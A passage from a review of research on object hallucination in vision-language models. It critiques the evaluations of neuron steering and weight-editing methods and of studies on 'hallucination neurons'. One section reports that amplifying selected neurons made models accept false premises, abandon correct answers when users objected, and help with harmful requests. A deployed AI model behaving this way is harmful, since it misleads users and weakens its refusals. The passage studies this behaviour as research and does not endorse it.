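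The results of Contrastive Neuron Steering, which strengthens the image encoder features that noise weakens, are the main evidence that reducing hallucination need not sacrifice correct detail. On AMBER, the method raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.4% and lowered the share of descriptions with an absent object from 36.4% to 34.7%. When Lyu and colleagues added it to VCD, a method that compares the model's word scores for the original image and a distorted copy, both measures improved by about two points each. One would expect these results if the method made the visual evidence clearer instead of making the model more cautious.

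The gain of 1.7 points is small, though, equal to about 17 descriptions across AMBER's 1,004 images. Lyu and colleagues also drew each word at random according to its probability, so scores would vary somewhat between runs, and they don't report by how much.

As with NoLan, part of the gain may also come from choosing the most probable word more often. On POPE's adversarial questions, Contrastive Neuron Steering raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 79.2%. Guo and colleagues' unmodified model got 85.1% by always choosing the most probable word. Testing Contrastive Neuron Steering under the same rule would show how much of the benefit remains.

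The POPE results also contain inconsistencies. POPE's three settings ask the same questions about present objects, so recall should be nearly constant across them. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has a recall of about 87% in all three. With steering, recall rises from 88.8% in the random setting to 91.9% in the adversarial one, which is more variation than chance would usually produce. For Qwen-VL in the random setting, the published accuracy (88.23%) and F1 (86.29%) can't both be right if half the questions are about present objects, because the number of false "yes" answers would have to be negative.

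On CHAIR, the share of captions that mention an object not in the image fell by 3.9 points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 1.0 point in LLaVA-NeXT. The CHAIR results don't include recall, so AMBER is the only test that shows whether the captions kept their correct objects.

### A weight edit "without performance degradation"

Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier weight edits damage the model because the directions they remove also carry ordinary meaning. MPD tries to avoid this in two steps. First, it takes the same kind of caption pairs as Nullu, subtracts from the altered captions' vectors whatever the accurate captions' vectors can account for, and treats the remainder as hallucination. It then edits only the 6,000 weight vectors per layer that align best with this remainder. According to the paper, this changes 42% fewer parameters in mPLUG-Owl2 and 37% fewer in MiniGPT-4.

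MPD lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 20.4% to 12.8% in LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 19.4% in MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 14.0% in mPLUG-Owl2. Captions were limited to 64 tokens, and the main results include BLEU but not recall or caption length. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same image. It fell from 15.72 to 15.31 in LLaVA-1.5 and rose in the other two models. However, a caption can leave out an object that is in the image and still score well on BLEU if the rest resembles the human captions.

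Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract that MPD preserves 97.4% of general generative capability "as evaluated on LLaVA-Bench and MME", but they don't show how they calculated this. The only obvious match is the ratio of LLaVA-1.5's BLEU scores (15.31/15.72), which comes from neither benchmark. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4V rates open-ended answers out of 10, LLaVA-1.5's scores rose from 5.59 to 6.39 for accuracy and from 4.72 to 5.52 for detail.

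The appendix has better evidence about correct detail, and some of it supports the claim. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose slightly while hallucination fell. OPOPE checks whether captions mention certain present and absent objects. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and precision on this test, from which recall can be calculated if half the objects are present. Recall rises from about 46% to 49% in LLaVA-1.5, and by a similar amount in the other two models. The calculation is rough because the published precision of the unmodified model has a spread of about 20 points.

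Other results contradict the paper's text. Zhu and colleagues write that MPD has the highest coverage in all three models, but in MiniGPT-4 coverage fell from 65.2% to 63.2%, though the share of descriptions that mention an absent object fell much further, from 69.2% to 45.7%. They also write that MPD scores highest on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 0 to 6, but LLaVA-1.5's average fell from 2.26 to 1.57, the lowest of the methods compared. On HallusionBench, a test that includes visual illusions, the figures for the edited mPLUG-Owl2 are identical to those for the edited MiniGPT-4, probably because of a copying error.

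Editing only layers 30 to 32 left hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 almost unchanged, at 20.1%, but lowered BLEU to 14.70, below its value after the full edit of layers 16 to 32. This is also odd, because if the edit damages the model by changing too many weights, changing fewer should do less damage. MPD may well preserve more detail than earlier edits, but these results don't fully support the phrase "without performance degradation".

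Nullu does less well in the same comparison. In LLaVA-1.5, coverage fell by 1.5 points and the share of descriptions with an absent object barely changed. In MiniGPT-4, coverage fell by 7.5 points and that share rose by 0.9 points. On MMHal-Bench, Nullu lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 2.26 to 1.61 but raised mPLUG-Owl2's from 2.00 to 2.19. These scores come from the developers of a competing method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but they suggest that Nullu's improvement on CHAIR came partly from naming fewer objects.

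### General ability at a different setting

Several of these papers also report scores on broader benchmarks to show that the intervention does no wider damage. These scores are useful only if they come from the same version of the model as the hallucination results. For FADE, Guo and colleagues used a different version of the model for each test. They removed all of layer 20's feed-forward output for captions, 60% of layer 18's for POPE, and 2% of layer 17's for MME, which covers perception tasks such as counting and reading text as well as some reasoning.

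With that tiny change, LLaVA-1.5's perception score on MME rose from 1,506 to 1,519. Removing half of layer 18's output, close to the POPE setting, lowered the perception score by 74 points and the reasoning score to 291, about 20% below its value with 1% removed. Guo and colleagues conclude that different tasks need different suppression strengths. But a user who wants captions and answers from one model would have to accept the loss or switch settings for each request.

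In newer models, the effects are smaller and less consistent. FADE lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 57.4% to 55.8% in Qwen3-VL, left it at 36.6% in Qwen2.5-VL, and raised it from 29.2% to 31.0% in InternVL3-8B. InternVL3-8B gained 3.1 points on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, and lost 2.0 on HallusionBench. The results for these models don't include recall.

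Contrastive Neuron Steering did better. At its default setting, LLaVA-1.5 improved slightly on all four general benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues used. Its overall MME score rose from 1,865 to 1,884, and its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.9% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. The baseline again sampled its words at random, so part of the improvement may come from more decisive answers.

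### What a fair test would report

Researchers should compare the recall of two models' captions after cutting them to the same number of words. In their work on attention heads, Sandhu and colleagues found that most of the apparent gain disappeared when they shortened the unmodified model's captions. Equal length isn't enough by itself, though, because PAI's captions were longer and still had lower recall.

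For yes-or-no questions, a test should report the share of present objects the model denies and the share of absent objects it says are present. It should also use the same prompt and decoding method as the strongest unmodified baseline, since these can change the error rates more than the intervention does.

Both kinds of test need results at several suppression strengths. Guo and colleagues' results for layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5 are a start. Removing 50% of the output gives 49.0% hallucination and 79.8% recall, removing 70% gives 47.4% and 78.6%, and removing everything gives 46.6% and 78.7%. Going from 70% to full removal therefore reduced hallucination slightly without reducing recall, which could not be seen from a single setting. Researchers should choose the strength on separate images and use it unchanged for every benchmark, including those for general ability.

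The same graph should include a second curve for the unmodified model when it is simply made more cautious. For captions, researchers would delete the object words with the lowest probability, a few more at a time, and record hallucination and recall at each step. With FADE, for example, 46.6% of captions mention an absent object at 78.7% recall. If the unmodified model produces fewer such captions at the same recall after deletion, there is no reason to suppress the layer. If it produces clearly more, the layer contributes to false objects in a way that deleting low-probability words can't correct.

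## Do the same neurons matter in other datasets and other models?

Most of the results so far come from LLaVA-1.5, and they could generalise in several ways. Suppose a search finds a neuron in layer 18 of that model that makes captions more likely to mention a fork. The search method generalises if it also finds a fork neuron somewhere in another model. The depth generalises if that neuron also lies a little past the middle of the network. The neuron itself generalises only if the neuron with the same layer and number has the same effect in another model, or on other questions, without a new search.

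Image studies mostly show that the same method works on other datasets and models. The direct tests of particular neurons use text questions, and they give little reason to expect that a list of neurons from one task will work on another.

### What researchers refit for each model

| Method | Work needed for a new model | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-absence detector | Score all neurons again, choose a threshold, train a new detector | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, mPLUG-Owl2, InstructBLIP, Qwen2-VL, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) |
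| FADE | Move the band of layers to the same relative depth, choose a layer and a strength | LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion), mPLUG-Owl2, InstructBLIP, InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL |
| Contrastive Neuron Steering | Train a new autoencoder if the image encoder is different | Several, including LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL |

The newest of these models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025.

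The experiments with the visual-absence detector come closest to testing fixed neurons on new images. Kim and colleagues trained a detector for each model on their own paired photographs, then applied it unchanged to POPE, SEED-Bench and R-Bench, which asks about relations between objects. The table shows how LLaVA-1.5's answers changed on four sets of questions.

| Questions | False "yes" answers | Correct "yes" answers |
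|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' own pairs | 52.0% → 22.5% | 95.2% → 89.5% |
| POPE, adversarial | 31.2% → 8.5% | 90.7% → 78.2% |
| R-Bench | 60.7% → 48.3% | 95.7% → 89.8% |
| SEED-Bench, spatial relations | 86.0% → 83.9% | 95.3% → 90.4% |

The detector removed more than half of the false "yes" answers on the kind of question it was trained on, about three quarters on POPE, and a fifth on R-Bench. On questions about position it removed almost none, and it still rejected some true statements. The weak result on position makes sense if the neurons compare single words with the picture. When a user asks whether the fork is to the left of the plate and it is actually to the right, both objects are in the photograph, so neither noun is a mismatch. The training pairs also differ only in a subject, a verb or an object, never in position.

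Across the six models with full results, the detector raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the researchers' own questions, 3.8 on adversarial POPE and 1.2 on R-Bench, where two models got worse. So the neurons still help with new photographs and new objects, but much less with a different kind of error.

There is less evidence that the same depth matters across models. Guo and colleagues identified layers 16 to 22 as the critical band in the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, and used the same relative depth in other models. In a model with 40 layers, that would be roughly layers 20 to 27. This assumes that layers at the same relative depth have the same function, and the effects are too small to confirm it. In mPLUG-Owl2, F1 rose by 0 to 0.4 points across nine combinations of POPE setting and image collection. Even in LLaVA-1.5, a layer outside the band did about as well as the best one inside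 it. Repeating the analysis of right and wrong answers in each model would test the assumption directly.

The features of an image encoder are more likely to carry over exactly to other models. Lyu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on ImageNet pictures passed through LLaVA-1.5's encoder, and they point out that it can be reused with any model that has the same encoder. The encoder runs before the language model, so its output for a photograph doesn't depend on which language model follows. Feature 2,480 will therefore respond to dogs in all of these models, provided that their developers haven't trained the encoder further. But if the feature activates when there is no dog, whether the model then mentions one also depends on the connector and the language model, which differ. With a different encoder, researchers have to train a new autoencoder, and its feature 2,480 could represent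 something unrelated to dogs.

### How H-Neurons selects its neurons

The direct tests of particular neurons all build on *H-Neurons*, a December 2025 study that used text questions to test six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and sampled ten answers to each question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the answer, such as "Paris" in "The capital is Paris".

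At each token, the researchers measured how much every neuron contributed to its feed-forward layer, using a score called CETT:

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\|a_j w_j\|}{\|\mathrm{FFN}(x)\|}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 2, its output direction has length 0.5, and the whole layer's output has length 20, the score is 0.05. The score measures how much a neuron adds to the layer's output, but not which words it makes more likely. A neuron that makes a wrong answer less likely can therefore score as high as one that makes it more likely.

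They averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. The averages $x_j$ went into a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight $\theta_j$ and estimates the probability that the tokens belong to a wrong answer:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j \theta_j x_j}}$$

The counterexamples were the tokens of correct answers and the remaining tokens of all responses. Without them, the classifier might have picked neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or whenever it writes anything.

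Training minimised the classifier's error plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. The researchers chose λ partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons silenced. If silencing them does little harm on that dataset, that is partly because λ was chosen this way.

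The selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the total, depending on the model. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of roughly 348,000 neurons were enough to classify 76.9% of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. Guessing would give 50%, so even the random neurons carry some information about errors, which suggests that many neurons do.

The same classifier also worked on other datasets without retraining. For Gemma 3 4B, it reached 70.7% on NQ-Open (web search questions) and 71.0% on BioASQ (biomedical questions). Across six models and four datasets, the selected neurons beat random ones in 23 of 24 cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the selected neurons scored 43.1% and random ones scored 50.6%.

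### The link to over-compliance

*H-Neurons* also claims that these neurons affect behaviour. The researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four kinds of test. At higher factors, the models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), repeated misleading statements from the prompt, gave up correct answers when the user objected, and helped with harmful requests.

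The researchers call this over-compliance and consider made-up answers one form of it, because the model answers the user's question even when it lacks the information to do so correctly. The trend wasn't uniform, since Gemma 3 4B's tendency to give in to objections rose and then fell as the factor increased. The published curves cover only the selected neurons, so they don't show whether tripling the activations of random neurons would also weaken a model's refusals.

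If these neurons have the same role when a model processes images, they might explain part of the tendency to answer "yes" on POPE. A question about a fork suggests that there is one, and a compliant model agrees. These neurons would be a less natural explanation for a caption that includes a nonexistent fork, since a request to describe a photograph doesn't mention forks.

### A replication with five checks

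Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in September 2026 with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They searched separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, using 2,000 questions from each, and selected two to nine neurons per search.

The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's results were slightly lower but ranked the datasets in the same order. The finding that a few neurons can predict errors therefore holds for both models on these datasets.

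The claim that these results exceed the original ones is harder to accept. Cavus and colleagues compare how far their AUROC exceeds chance with how far the original classifier's accuracy exceeds that of one using random neurons, which is a different quantity. They also changed the labels, counting a question as hallucinated if none of its ten answers was correct and treating refusals as incorrect. *H-Neurons* had excluded questions that the model consistently declined. A neuron associated with "I don't know" responses could therefore help the replication's classifier predict the hallucination label, even though a refusal is not a hallucination.

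The replication's main contribution is five checks on whether the selected neurons are special. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does a selected neuron correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one? | Yes for 19 of 22 |
| Do resampled training data lead to the same neurons? | Average overlap 0.47 (TriviaQA), 0.69 (BioASQ), 0.45 (NQ-Open) |
| Does a different penalty rank the same neurons highest? | Yes for 10%, 25% and 0% of them |
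| Does silencing them do more than silencing random neurons from the same layers? | Slightly (TriviaQA) |
| Do different datasets lead to the same neurons? | TriviaQA and BioASQ share four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, BioASQ and NQ-Open share none |

The second check measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. An overlap of 0.47 therefore means that about a third of the neurons change when the training examples change.

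The penalty is a likely reason. Suppose two neurons always have the same score and the classifier needs a combined weight of 2. The penalty $|\theta_1| + |\theta_2|$ is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 1. Tiny differences in the data then determine which neuron gets the weight, and the other may get none. The alternative penalty in the third check, $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$, is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so it spreads weight over similar neurons. The two penalties favour different neurons here, so the short list probably represents a larger group.

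However, Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds behind these checks are rules of thumb. With about 348,000 neurons in the model, an ordinary neuron may also have a close correlate somewhere. Correlated neurons can also be active on the same tokens but push towards different words, so silencing one may not have the same effect as silencing the other. Cavus and colleagues propose intervening on the close correlates as a future test. If that changed the answers as much as silencing the selected neurons does, it would be hard to maintain that the selected neurons are special.

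### Silencing didn't improve the answers

In the TriviaQA test described earlier, silencing the selected neurons lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for random neurons. If the selected neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered it, by 0.6 points. Silencing might still have turned some wrong answers into refusals, but accuracy alone can't show this because the scoring treats both as wrong.

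Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the silenced model with the unmodified one, not with a model in which random neurons were silenced. The results for selected and random neurons differ by one percentage point, or five answers out of 500.

The result for MedGemma on BioASQ is stranger, because silencing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as silencing the selected ones. Silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while silencing random neurons raised it to 0.504.

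### Prediction without the same neurons

No neuron appears in the selections for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, far more than chance would produce if every neuron were equally likely to be chosen. That is a weak standard, because strongly active neurons are more likely to be useful to any classifier. The best candidate for a general role is neuron 4146 in layer 16. It was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma 3 4B, and for BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues didn't silence it on its own.

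A classifier can still work on a dataset even if training on that dataset would have selected different neurons. The classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two datasets' selections have no neurons in common. This fits with neurons having close correlates, which can carry much the same signal. AUROC averaged 0.73 across all six ways of training on one dataset and testing on another, compared with 0.83 when both used the same dataset.

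AUROC only measures ranking, though, and a detector also needs a cut-off. The classifier trained on BioASQ ranked TriviaQA answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.626, but at its original cut-off its balanced accuracy was 50.2%, about the same as guessing. Setting a new cut-off for TriviaQA would require labelled answers from that dataset.

### Six tasks and five models

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, April 2026) provides the clearest evidence against general hallucination neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used TriviaQA and five other datasets of 1,000 questions each, which cover identifying the holding of a legal case, judging the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgement, and finding vulnerabilities in code. They trained a sparse classifier on each dataset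 and tested it on all six.

The average AUROC was 0.783 within a dataset and 0.563 across datasets. In the table, rows show the training set, columns show the test set, and each figure is an average over the five models.

| | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
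| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | **0.80** | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morals | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | **0.59** |

Code lowers the average because the classifiers barely work on code even without transfer. Excluding code raises the average across datasets only to 0.59, so it isn't the main reason for the gap. The gap appeared in all five models, ranging from 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear relation to model size.

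Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but their datasets differ in answer format as well as topic. The classifier transfers well only between the law and science datasets, which are both multiple choice. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science share structured reasoning, but the classifier may just have learned to recognize wrong multiple-choice answers.

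The form of the answer could also explain their most surprising result, that AUROC sometimes fell far below 0.5. In the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron-Mini, for example, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions. They interpret this as neurons that signal errors in one field and correct answers in another. But suppose the model's mistakes on code are mostly false "yes" answers and its mistakes on moral questions are mostly false "no" answers. A neuron that is active whenever the model is about to say "yes" would then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, even if it had nothing to do with hallucination.

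POPE has the same problem. In Guo and colleagues' adversarial tests, LLaVA-1.5's errors were mostly false "no" answers on COCO images and mostly false "yes" answers on A-OKVQA images. A neuron that promotes "yes" answers would therefore seem to prevent errors on COCO and cause them on A-OKVQA. Researchers who use POPE to find hallucination neurons should compare correct "yes" answers with incorrect ones, and analyze "no" answers separately.

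### Why the replication found more transfer

In the replication, a classifier trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, no classifier trained on TriviaQA averaged more than 0.634 on another dataset. The replication's classifier probably transferred better because all three of its datasets ask for a short fact, such as the name of a person or a gene. A model fails on them in a similar way, by producing a name it can't recall properly. Mislabelling the sentiment of a news item is a different kind of mistake, and many people wouldn't call it a hallucination.

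The labels also differ. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten tries or in none, which removes the uncertain cases. Vaddi and Vaddi labelled single answers, and some will be lucky guesses or slips that no stable signal could predict. They also scored neurons without dividing by the length of the layer's output, so the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing.

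The selections were about equally unstable in both. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds, the average Jaccard index between the selections was 0.47. They interpret this moderate agreement as a sign of real signal, but it also means that changing only the seed replaced about a third of the neurons. The selections also changed when the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering. For Nemotron-Mini on TriviaQA, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55.

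Vaddi and Vaddi also silenced the selected neurons in three models and tested them on 200 new questions per dataset. The share of wrong answers rose by 0.19 points on the dataset the neurons came from and by 0.01 points on the others, and neither change was significant. Tripling the activations had no significant effect. They conclude that the neurons indicate errors but have little influence over them. They also warn that silencing neurons from the wrong field could increase hallucination. However, they infer this from the classifiers, and their own intervention had almost no effect.

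This doesn't directly contradict the over-compliance result, because *H-Neurons* measured whether models accepted false premises and harmful requests, while Vaddi and Vaddi measured correct answers. A neuron might affect how readily a model complies with a request without affecting whether it can answer correctly. For object hallucination, the distinction would matter most on yes-or-no questions.

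### When neuron numbers can match

A neuron's number is arbitrary. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged. If two models start training from different random weights, neuron 4146 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 4146 in the other than any other neuron in that layer. Even if both models learn a fork neuron, it will almost certainly have a different number in each.

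Vision-language models are often an exception, because developers usually build them by training an existing language model further. Each neuron starts with its weights from the language model and changes gradually. *H-Neurons* provides some evidence that neurons keep their role during further training. Classifiers trained on chat models also predicted errors in the base models they were built from, with an AUROC above chance for all six models and all three datasets. The weights of the selected neurons had also changed less than average. However, that further training used text, and learning to process images may change a neuron more.

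Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared pairs of models with a common origin, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which processes only text. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B written maths problems and Qwen2.5-VL-7B geometry problems with diagrams. In each model, they looked for units whose removal would clearly change their layer's output on every problem, and matched these units by position. In this pair, 4,703 of the 6,312 units that mattered in at least one model (74.5%) mattered in both. Across five pairs, the shared proportion ranged from 48.0% to 74.5%.

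The result shows that matching by number is possible, but it provides little evidence about hallucination neurons because the task was mathematics and the researchers also counted rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons. Most of the shared units belong to the part of attention that determines which positions a token can draw information from, so they aren't feed-forward neurons.

The models may also need the shared units for any task. When Cui and colleagues silenced them, scores on all their benchmarks fell to zero, including POPE and MME, where even guessing earns points, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. Silencing the same number of random units from the same layers lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score only from 86.2 to 75.9. Units this essential are likely to keep their role when a language model is trained to process images, but a neuron that slightly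 raises the chance of a wrong answer might not.

### The missing test on images

None of these studies finds hallucination neurons with text questions and then tests them on questions about images. The test could be done within one model, because Gemma 3 4B, where Cavus and colleagues selected their neurons, also accepts images. They asked it only text questions.

Researchers could have Gemma 3 4B caption photographs and record the contributions of the TriviaQA neurons at each object word. If the classifier trained on trivia gave false objects higher scores than real ones at the same position in the caption, the signal would carry over from text to images. To test whether these particular neurons matter, researchers could compare them with random neurons from the same layers and with neurons that closely correlate with them. They could then silence each set and count how many false and how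 many real objects disappeared from the captions.

The studies on text suggest the result will be weak, since the signal hardly carried over even from trivia to school science. But the result may depend on where a false object comes from. If the image encoder wrongly encodes a fork, the language model's output matches its input, and a neuron that responds to made-up facts has no obvious reason to be active. That neuron might be active if the fork comes from the language prior, because the model is then guessing much as it does on a trivia question it can't answer.

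Wang, Yang and colleagues' masking test could help separate these cases, since masking the patches that the model had attended to removed some false objects but not others. If the trivia neurons were more active for the false objects that persisted than for those that disappeared, that would suggest that made-up facts and some made-up objects share a mechanism. If they were equally active for both, or no more active than for real objects, researchers would have to use images from the start to search for the neurons behind object hallucination.
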